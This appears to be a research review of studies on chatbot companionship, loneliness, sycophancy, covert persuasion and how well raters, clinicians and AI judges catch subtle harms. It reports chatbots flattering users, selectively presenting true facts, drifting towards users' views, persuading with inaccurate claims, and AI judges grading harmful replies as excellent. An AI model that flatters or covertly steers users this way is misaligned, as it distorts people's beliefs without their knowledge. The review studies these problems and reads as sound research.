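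At the end of the randomised trial, participants were on average less lonely but also socialised less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. It could isolate only the effects of what it varied, which were the voice and the topic. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports in its revised analysis that the assigned conditions had no significant effects.

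Phang and colleagues report some advantages for voice after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the voice may have affected how long people talked. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users. Comparing only people with similar usage loses the benefit of random assignment, so the groups may differ in other ways.

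The clearest pattern in the trial was among people who chose to use ChatGPT more than they had to. By the end, the heaviest users were more emotionally dependent, socialised less and showed more problematic use than at the start. The correlation between usage and change in socialising was −0.22, so differences in usage accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how people's socialising changed.

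Nobody assigned people to heavy use, so the correlation has several possible explanations. Chatting may have displaced time with friends. People who already had little social contact may have turned to the chatbot, and those who started with less did use it slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much people socialised at the start and still found that longer use predicted less socialising, so initial isolation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But that adjustment doesn't account for events during the month. A woman whose partner left her in the second week might stay at home and talk to ChatGPT for hours, and she would have withdrawn from her friends even without it.

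A stronger test would randomly encourage some people to talk for an hour a day and limit others to five minutes. But an assigned hour may not affect people the same way as an hour they crave. Phang and colleagues suspect that giving people fixed tasks and voices made them less emotionally involved than they would have been if they had chosen their own. If so, the trial underestimates the effects on the people most at risk.

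### A year with an AI companion

Harms that take months to develop would not show up in a four-week trial. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. The surveys covered how intensively people used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, how much they confided in them, and how well their lives were going.

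People who used the chatbots heavily at first were more likely to still be using them a year later, and tended to still be heavy users. A company that tracks customer retention would count this as a success. But at the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with other people in person, which in turn was associated with lower well-being. This held after the researchers accounted for people's well-being at the start.

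The links were weak. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity reported spending 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and spending one standard deviation less time with others was associated with well-being about 0.15 standard deviations lower. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of less than 0.03 standard deviations, which would be hard to notice in any one person's life.

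Although the study lasted a year, the researchers measured that year's chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. For example, someone who moves to a city where they know nobody may become unhappy and start using a companion chatbot because of it. More than 60% of the original participants also didn't complete the second survey, and they may have fared better or worse than the rest.

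Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with other people, but Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect on social time. Dissatisfaction may come first, and people may start to see less of their friends later. Alternatively, chatbots may have little effect on social time, and isolated people may just use them more. Only a longer randomised trial could decide between these explanations.

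### Trials in which companions reduced loneliness

There is also evidence that AI companions help lonely people. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. It also describes structured mental health programmes that reduced anxiety and improved well-being, especially among people who were lonelier or had less support. Someone with nobody to call may be much better off with a friendly chatbot than with no company, which is often the realistic alternative.

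These benefits and the harms in the longer studies can both be real, because the researchers measured different things. A companion can relieve loneliness for an evening without making it easier to cope when the companion is unavailable. In longer use, however, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* also reports that people turned to companions because they were lonely and then became more disconnected from others. A short experiment that measures loneliness just after a chat is close to an in-the-moment rating and misses the same harms.

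A fairer comparison would track benefits and harms in the same people for weeks and include a control group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a preregistered trial that comes close, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

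This result counts against both the view that companions are inherently addictive and the expectation that they will cure loneliness. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of around 0.4 standard deviations or more, twice the size of the effect on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. It also assigned people to a companion whether or not they wanted one, so the average could hide a few who benefited and a few who came to need it.

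*Irresponsible Counselors* cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which one group of companion users, called "satisfied dependents," reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. These users could truthfully give the chatbot a high rating for making them feel less alone, even while finding it hard to stop using it.

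## Can people tell when a chatbot has changed their mind?

Some people who depend on a chatbot eventually realise it, and a few go to a forum for help. Someone whose opinion a chatbot has changed has less to notice. The woman who came to support clearing the forest regards her new view as her own. She could give a researcher several reasons for supporting the development, but she would have nothing to report if asked what had gone wrong in the conversation.

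Those reasons may be good. Perhaps the assistant told her that a third of the town is out of work, which she hadn't known, and she was right to change her mind. Or perhaps it listed every job the development would create but didn't mention that a disused factory site would do just as well. Either way, she read true statements, enjoyed a clear explanation and changed her mind, so she would probably give the conversation the same rating.

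### Sound reasons and other kinds of influence

An assistant can change a person's mind with sound reasons, which are true and relevant information that would still convince her if she knew how the assistant had chosen it. It can also change her mind by presenting true facts from only one side, by framing the question from a particular angle, or by agreeing with a hunch so that she becomes certain of it. The last three methods require neither false statements nor any intent to persuade.

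*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) isolates the effect of selecting which examples to show, using a game in which players tried to guess the rule behind number sequences. The true rule allowed any even numbers. If a player guessed that the numbers must go up by two, the chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both examples fit the true rule, but neither could show the player that 6, 40, 2 fits too.

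The examples also mislead her if she takes them for random samples. If one in ten even sequences goes up by two, such a sequence is ten times as likely to appear when her guess is right as when any even numbers will do. A perfectly logical player therefore multiplies the odds on her guess by ten with each example. After two examples, the odds have risen a hundredfold, but she is no closer to the truth. In the experiment, an unmodified GPT chatbot behaved indistinguishably from one instructed to confirm the player's guess. Of the players who saw random sequences instead, 29.5% found the rule, nearly five times the share among those using the unmodified chatbot.

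The University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (UW News, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans an ordinary, a liberal or a conservative version of ChatGPT. Hidden instructions produced the bias, and nobody warned the participants about it, according to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*. In one task, participants gave an opinion on an obscure subject such as covenant marriage, discussed it with the chatbot, and gave their opinion again. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean its way than those who used the ordinary version. Framing seems to explain much of this effect, since UW News reports that the biased versions often tried to persuade people by changing how they framed the topic.

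Chatbots don't need hidden instructions to agree with users. *AI Pandering* tested chatbots on simulated users with different politics. The chatbots drifted towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on the user. Such agreement tends to entrench people's existing opinions rather than reverse them, which makes the influence even harder to notice.

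### Writing with a slanted assistant

The clearest figures on awareness come from an older experiment with a writing assistant rather than a chatbot. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, and the researchers had set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

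The suggestions affected both what people wrote and what they thought. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. This is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant produced one of 0.19 in the other direction. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote noticeably more in favour of their assistant's view, so laziness doesn't explain the effect well.

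Most participants did not notice that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced. Only 10% of those who already shared its opinion noticed, compared with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion. More than half of those who disagreed with the assistant called its suggestions balanced and reasonable. About 34% of participants who shared its opinion and 20% of those who opposed it thought it had influenced their argument. People apparently detect bias mainly by comparing what they read with what they already believe, which works poorly when those beliefs are changing.

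Jakesch and colleagues asked participants only at the end of the study what they had thought before the task, because asking beforehand might have made them feel committed to their opinions. These recollections differed by 0.14 standard deviations depending on which assistant participants had used. The researchers mention the difference only as a flaw in the measure, and it may partly be chance. But we would also expect it if some people had changed their minds and then remembered holding their new opinion all along.

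That experiment covered only one topic and used a deliberately strong slant and GPT-3, a model from years ago. A larger follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, supports the result. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons, where people tend to have firmer views. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, though this is a news aggregator's summary.

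In the follow-up, warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. This is probably because participants had helped write the biased text, and people often adjust their attitudes to fit what they have written.

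### Agreeable chatbots and political opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that, unlike writing assistants, give users a conversation to enjoy. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot and chose it when they could. They also considered it unbiased and the disagreeable one highly biased, much as people in the experiments on quarrels called a flattering model objective.

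Rathje and colleagues separated two features of sycophantic chatbots. One-sided presentation of facts accounted for users' more extreme and certain opinions, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. If this holds up, ratings mostly measure how users respond to validation, not how much the reply persuades them. A company could remove every compliment and lower satisfaction a little without changing the chatbot's effect on opinions. The work was still a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. It mainly compares agreement with disagreement, so it is less informative about how people would respond to a neutral chatbot.

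### Facts that nobody checks

A chatbot that tries to persuade people can be more effective than very capable human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

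Elite debaters, including four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Of the participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message to the debaters' 54, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the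 partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. An earlier study in *Science*, summarised in LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), was more worrying because the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Participants rated the AI higher than the canvasser on all 14 questions about how their partner had encouraged them to give. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that these ratings partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. If so, persuading people raises the ratings they give,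 however good or bad the reasons were.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to an AI or ask them to guess. Their questions about the conversation were mostly about the partner, so the experiments show how far opinions moved but not how many people noticed that theirs had changed.

### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

One common proposal is to label AI-written text. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Of those who saw a label, 92% believed it, but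 the labels had no detectable effect on this rise. Support rose by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with none, and the margin of error rules out the AI label reducing the message's effect by more than about 1.7 points.

Gallegos and colleagues chose subjects on which few people have strong opinions, corrected the factual errors in the messages, and called the AI an expert. A plainer label might have more effect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes experiments in which people found identical arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI. Labels also work better on pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in what an AI-made image implied, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A plausible explanation is that a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, while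 an argument's quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. The woman with the forest already knows she is talking to an AI, so a label doesn't help her find out about the factory site.

### When a change of mind is a benefit

A change of opinion isn't always harmful. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to the particular evidence they had given. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. A 20% fall would only take someone from 80 out of 100 to 64, and most participants still believed the theory to some degree, according to Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's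 belief in conspiracy theories*.

*Science* has since attached an expression of concern to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that Costello and colleagues had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that the public dataset contained stray rows. They report that the corrected results have the same direction, significance and substantive size. Their corrected data, posted in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers with complete answers and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The finding therefore looks sound, although the journal was still evaluating the correction when it published the notice.

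Hackenburg and colleagues cite a later paper by Costello and others in which AI also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Suppose a chatbot talks one man out of believing that the moon landings were faked and talks another into believing it. Each has read many specific claims, feels that he has learned something, and thinks that he was wrong before. If both give the chatbot a thumbs-up, their ratings are identical, even though it helped the first man and harmed the second.

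Low ratings don't reliably identify harmful influence either. People regarded chatbots that challenged their views as highly biased, so a user might well give an accurate correction a low rating. Training that penalised every reply that changes somebody's mind would also discourage chatbots from debunking false beliefs, and it would not penalise agreement that makes existing opinions more extreme.

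### What could separate the two cases

Checking the claims is the most direct way to tell the two men's conversations apart. Hackenburg and colleagues automated this by extracting the factual claims from each message and then verifying them with web searches. This would catch falsehoods that users miss, but not the selective use of true information, since every sequence in the guessing game fitted the rule and every job on the woman's list could be real. To catch that, a checker also has to judge what a fair account would have included, which is much harder to automate.

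Measuring opinions before and after a conversation can reveal influence that nobody reports. The first measurement should be taken before the conversation because people may misremember their earlier views. A company could randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant and find that one version steadily moves its users towards one side of a question, even though both get the same ratings. The measurement gives only the size and direction of the change, so the debunking dialogues and the biased versions of ChatGPT would both show up as influence.

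A third approach is for the researcher to tell the woman that the assistant had instructions to favour the development, show her what it left out, and ask for her opinion again. If she returned to her old opinion, the influence had depended on her not knowing. If she kept the new one, we would learn less, because warning people afterwards did not undo the effect of the slanted writing assistants. The omitted evidence is probably more useful to her than the warning. Players of the guessing game did better when they saw sequences that a confirming chatbot would never have shown them, and nobody had to tell them that the chatbot was biased.

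### Months later, and outside experiments

It is uncertain how long these changes last. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people directly after the writing task. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 rated the policies a second time, five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating. A single conversation may therefore matter little in the long run, though the debunking dialogues may be an exception. But people talk to assistants repeatedly, often about the same concerns, and no experiment has tested whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

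Even less is known about ordinary use. Most of these experiments paid people to discuss a subject the researchers chose, with a model instructed to take a side. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to get 15 minutes of sustained attention from unpaid people. But a user who brings her own question to an assistant she trusts may be easier to influence than a survey participant. Researchers at Penn State and MIT observed 38 people using a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks, and found that stored details about a user can make the chatbot more likely to agree with him or mirror his views. They did not measure whether the users' opinions changed.

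## Do outside raters, clinicians and AI judges see what the user misses?

When users can't tell that a conversation has harmed them, someone else has to notice. Outside raters and AI judges have an advantage because the AI's replies don't flatter them or affect their relationships. But most of the forms they use to record their judgments have no place to report this kind of harm.

### What the lists of harms include

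In 2022, Anthropic published data in which crowdworkers had compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. The company mostly let the workers decide what the two words meant. For the harm data, it had them try to provoke the model, for example by asking for help with a robbery or drawing it into abusive language, and then pick the more harmful of two replies. This shows how a model treats people who want to misuse it, but workers doing this task are unlikely to discover that the model agrees too readily with people about their families.

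Later lists are more explicit. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that Meta released in 2025, has 14 categories: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and abuse of code interpreters. The first version of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12 similar categories. Neither list includes flattery, validation of delusions, emotional dependence or covert persuasion.

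Raters can therefore label a welcomed harm only if it also fits another category. For example, if an assistant agrees with a man that his doctor is poisoning him and suggests that he stop taking his tablets, a rater can mark the reply as bad medical advice, but no label covers the agreement alone.

Mental health researchers have written lists that come closer. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) introduces VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) simulates users with psychiatric vulnerabilities, and *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates teenagers. The table compares these lists with the general ones and with the risks that Jafari and colleagues chose for their three psychiatrists.

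| List | Flattery | Delusions | Dependence | Unnoticed persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 and AILuminate | No | No | No | No |
| Jafari and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| VERA-MH, 2026 version | Only validation that may reinforce harm | No | Yes | No |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mock and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The gap in the last column is understandable, because these lists deal with mental health and the woman who changed her mind about the forest isn't ill. But it means no rater using these lists would record what happened to her.

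### What readers miss when they are told to look

Adding a category helps only if raters can recognise examples of it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues tested whether raters can recognise endorsement in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answer 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist, for a total of about 9,000 replies.

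With a clinical psychologist, they defined nine things that a reply might do. A rater decides whether each one is present and, if so, how strong it is on a scale from 1 to 4. A statistical analysis sorted the nine into three groups:

- Soothing means treating the user's feelings as understandable, calming the user down, or affirming the user's worth.
- Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining why people react as the user did, or gently questioning the user's moral view.
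- Endorsing means stating the user's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing about who is to blame, or making the user more upset.

On the scale for guesses about motives, "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate" scores 1 because it leaves the interpretation with the user, while "They clearly don't respect you" scores 3.

Two AI judges, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the replies. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80 to 93% of them, and each endorsing behaviour in 19 to 40%. The correlation between a reply's soothing and endorsing scores was only 0.04, so a rater can't tell from how soothing a reply is whether it takes the user's side.

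The friend and therapist instructions were each two short sentences long, but they changed the replies in opposite ways. The table shows, in standard deviations, how each set of replies differed from replies written without instructions.

| Instruction | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend's replies were 13 percentage points more likely than replies in the other role to treat a guess about motives or outcomes as fact, and 7 points more likely to agree about blame. Heated language was about equally common in both roles, so the friend's endorsement didn't come from getting angry on the user's behalf. Venting posts also drew more endorsement than posts asking for advice.

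Chi and colleagues then recruited 94 American adults with no clinical training. Each read one post with its three replies, without knowing that an AI had written them, and scored the replies on a simplified version of the same form. About three people rated each of 90 replies. Two annotators from a university counselling programme had independently coded 60 of these replies, so the researchers could compare the lay ratings with the annotators' codes.

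Both trained annotators marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 instances, and the majority of lay raters agreed in 18 of them (60%). When both annotators marked such a behaviour as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay majority missed the other 12 instances even though the form described each behaviour and asked about it directly.

Suppose a company used such raters to label harms, and 30 of every 100 replies contained a particular endorsing behaviour. At these rates, the raters would flag 18 of those 30 and about 10 of the other 70. They would miss 12 endorsements, and more than a third of their flags would be wrong. Real labels would probably be less accurate, because these rates come from cases on which both trained annotators agreed, and those cases are presumably clearer.

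With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The lay raters also caught only 67% of reframing, so the study doesn't show that endorsement is much harder to detect than other subtle behaviours. The lay raters' low agreement with each other is better evidence that endorsement is especially hard to detect. Their reliability was 0.08 for endorsing, compared with 0.29 for soothing and 0.27 for reframing, where 1 would be perfect.

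The same people also rated how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The average ratings did not differ meaningfully: 2.87 for the friend's replies, 2.78 for the therapist's and 2.73 for the uninstructed ones. In the experiments on quarrels, people gave higher ratings to replies that took their own side. The readers here had no side, which may have removed the appeal of flattery, but they didn't prefer the therapist's replies either. Preference labels from these readers would not have rewarded endorsement much or discouraged it.

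This comparison is a weak test, however. The friend and the therapist differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, so their average ratings would have been close even if readers disliked endorsement. A better test would compare an endorsing and a non-endorsing reply to the same post, with everything else held constant. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) describes suitable material, pairing each of 500 users' situations with a harmful, a neutral and a productive reply, matched for length and for how supportive they sound.

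Chi and colleagues studied only the first reply to each post, so their study leaves out harms that build up over a conversation. In the simulations by Mock and colleagues, chatbots failed the criterion on emotional dependence 17.6 percentage points more often when the teenager turned down a suggestion of outside help than when the teenager accepted it. Raters who read only the first reply can't see how the chatbot responds to that refusal.

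### An AI judge that found almost everything excellent

Before a company relies on an AI judge, it needs to know whether the judge would reach the same conclusions as a clinician. An early trial of VERA-MH tested this, with discouraging results. One language model played users at various levels of suicide risk, a chatbot replied, and an AI judge graded the chatbot on five questions, such as whether it noticed the risk and took appropriate action. Fifteen licensed clinicians graded the same conversations, with at least three grading each one.

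The AI judge gave the top grade, "best practice", in 88% of its ratings, compared with 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians gave the worst grade, "actively damaging", 7% of the time, and the judge never used it. In nearly three-quarters of the mismatches, the judge chose best practice and a clinician chose missed opportunity or neutral.

Two clinicians grading the same conversation also disagreed with each other, giving different grades 57% of the time. Belli and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to brief training and to grades that were hard to tell apart.

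This makes the judge's leniency easy to overlook. Depending on the question, the judge matched individual clinicians 41 to 60% of the time, while clinicians matched each other 36 to 48% of the time. The judge looks at least as good as another clinician by this measure, but so would a program that rated every conversation "best practice" without reading it. That program would have matched 46% of the clinicians' ratings, more than the clinicians' 43% agreement with each other. When experts disagree this much, a company also needs to compare how often the judge and the experts use each grade, especially the worst one.

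### The same test with a more specific form

The later validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used a form with 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear question about suicidal thoughts. Six clinicians trained on the form, and three of them rated each of 90 conversations. The AI judge got the same items and instructions.

Four AI judges' agreement with the clinicians' majority grade ranged from 0.77 to 0.82, at least as high as the clinicians' own agreement of 0.77. The leniency had also largely disappeared. GPT-4o, the main judge, gave the worst grade in 21.8% of its ratings, compared with 23.9% for the clinicians. But depending on the model, the judges still missed 15 to 23% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus placed in the worst grade.

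The form was probably an important reason for the improvement, though the researchers had also changed the conversations, the clinicians' training and the judge. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which develops VERA-MH, and clinicians from elsewhere might interpret the items differently.

A more serious limitation is that the study contains very little welcomed harm. The form includes validation that may reinforce harm, and encouraging reliance on AI instead of human help. GPT-4o gave the worst grade 98 times, but neither was ever the reported reason. In 95 cases, the chatbot had left something out, such as a question about suicidal thoughts or the number of a crisis line. Two of the other three cases involved information about suicide methods, and one involved a diagnosis.

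The high agreement therefore mostly shows that AI judges and clinicians can both tell whether a chatbot asked a question or gave a phone number, which a reader can check in the transcript. The study provides almost no evidence about whether judges can tell when a chatbot has been too understanding, which requires a view of how understanding it should have been.

Even with this form, clinicians' most common disagreement, in 27.5% of cases, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". One harmful item puts a reply in the worst grade, so two clinicians who agree on almost every item can still grade it at opposite ends of the scale.

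### Judging support that makes things worse

Weilnhammer and colleagues studied harm from supportive behaviour more directly. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users who each had one of five vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and insecure attachment, and wanted one of six things, such as confirmation of a belief or someone to depend on. These simulated users had 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and Claude models scored how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

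The scores rose as conversations continued, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. Users without a psychiatric vulnerability who wanted the same six things got replies that were less concerning. The researchers conclude that validation and empathy can strengthen the thoughts that keep someone ill, even when the same behaviour would be harmless with somebody else.

Twenty-seven clinicians then gave 488 ratings of individual replies. Their ratings correlated with the AI judge's at 0.49 and with each other's at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with the clinicians slightly more than they agreed with each other, but neither correlation is high. The judge's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the clinicians' ratings.

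Other checks came out much better. Two AI judges from different companies correlated at 0.91 on whole conversations, and a psychiatrist who scored a third of the conversations agreed well with the judge, at 0.73. But he had helped to write the user profiles and choose the scales, so he and the judge shared the same idea of what counts as a problem. Agreement between two AI judges is also weak evidence that either is right, because language models learn from much of the same text. Chi and colleagues warn that AI judges may share blind spots with the models they grade.

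The audit also bears on whether early agreement with a user's beliefs causes a chatbot to fail later. The researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next replies were less concerning than in an unaltered copy of the conversation, for at least five further exchanges. The difference averaged only about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale, and an AI judge did the scoring. But if the result holds for real users, catching the first bad reply would help more than catching a later one.

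The criteria in *SAFE-Teen* explicitly cover possible delusions and emotional dependence. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. To choose an AI judge, they had ten clinicians review 30 of the conversations, three per conversation. At least two of the three agreed in 612 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same answer in 91% of these.

This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because in most of the 612 cases the criterion did not apply, which is easy to agree on. A conversation about exam stress, for example, clearly does not involve an eating disorder. The clinicians' majority and the judge both graded the chatbot's handling in only 58 cases, where their agreement was 0.66. Across 22 criteria, that is an average of fewer than three cases each, too few to show whether the judge can recognise encouragement of emotional dependence.

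The results on emotional dependence also vary greatly with what a rater counts as a failure. When the researchers told the chatbots that the user was a teenager and instructed them to avoid creating emotional dependence, outright failures fell from 54% to 15%. But "partly met" grades rose from 42% to 67%, so fully satisfactory results rose only from about 4% to 18%. The clinicians reported that partial and complete failures were hard to tell apart. A company could call the same chatbots much safer or still mostly inadequate, depending on which grades it counted.

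AI judges can also rank replies correctly and still misjudge which ones are harmful. Yu and Rau found that language models reproduced people's ranking of replies from critical to glorifying, but used the scale differently. This difference matters little when comparing two versions of an assistant, but it matters when labelling replies as harmful, because that requires a cut-off on the scale.

### Why the judge seems to agree better than the experts do

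The studies in the table used different measures, so figures can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Study | What the raters judged | Clinicians with each other | AI judge with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | Suicide risk, early form | Same grade 43% of the time | Same grade 41–60% of the time |
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | Suicide risk, 30-item form | 0.77 | 0.77–0.82 with their consensus |
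| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Concerning behaviour in one reply | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Mock and colleagues | 22 safety criteria for teenagers | 0.55 | 0.63 with their majority |
| Chi and colleagues | Endorsement | 0.40 | 0.63–0.65 with their average |

In nearly every row, the AI judge agrees with the clinicians at least as well as they agree with each other. This is partly because a consensus or an average smooths out individual quirks, which makes it easier to agree with than one person. If two clinicians' scores correlate at 0.40 because each adds independent noise to the same underlying judgment, a third rater with the same amount of independent noise would correlate at about 0.48 with their average, despite being no better than either clinician. When the VERA-MH researchers added GPT-4o to the clinicians as another rater, overall agreement was 0.76, almost exactly what it had been without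 the judge.

AI judges are also more consistent than people. When the same model graded the VERA-MH conversations five times, its gradings agreed with each other at between 0.92 and 0.98. Consistency is useful for comparing two chatbots, but it doesn't make a judge accurate, since the lenient judge in the early trial could also have been perfectly consistent.

### What distance, expertise and a precise question can do

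Distance probably explains why the lay readers did not prefer the friend's replies, but it didn't help them notice endorsement. It also doesn't provide the facts that only the man knows.

Expertise helps more with some behaviours than with others. The two trained annotators agreed well about soothing (0.80) but much less about endorsement (0.40), although with 60 replies the endorsement figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. Experts can also notice problems that no form covers, as OpenAI's testers did when they felt that something was off about an update. But such a feeling is hard to turn into a label because it doesn't specify what the next rater should mark.

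Asking raters a precise question seems to help most, at least with things they can find in the text, and it can even reveal some unnoticed persuasion. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an AI judge read 10,022 conversations and recorded which considerations the chatbot had raised. Four research assistants did the same for a sample of 160. The research assistants agreed with each other on 72.9% of the considerations, and the AI judge agreed with them on 79.0%. A rater with a list of points about the forest development could mark that the chatbot had mentioned the jobs but not the disused factory site, without guessing whether anyone had changed their mind.

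But the list can include the factory site only if someone already knows about it. Even raters who answer such questions perfectly describe only the reply, not the harm. For example, they can establish that reply A endorses the man's account, but not whether he deserved the endorsement.

To turn the description into a harm label, somebody has to decide how much endorsement, sympathy or reliance is too much, and experts disagree about that. Some psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study gave consistently higher scores than others, by an average of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. On one factor, their agreement was −0.203, which is worse than chance. The clinicians who calibrated *SAFE-Teen* still disagreed after two rounds of discussion, for example about whether a chatbot should ask about risks the teenager hasn't raised or whether introducing them would do harm.

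Psychiatrists have the same problem when they assess patients in person. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the American diagnostic manual in which agreement ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgment predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. Clinicians are unlikely to do better with a transcript.

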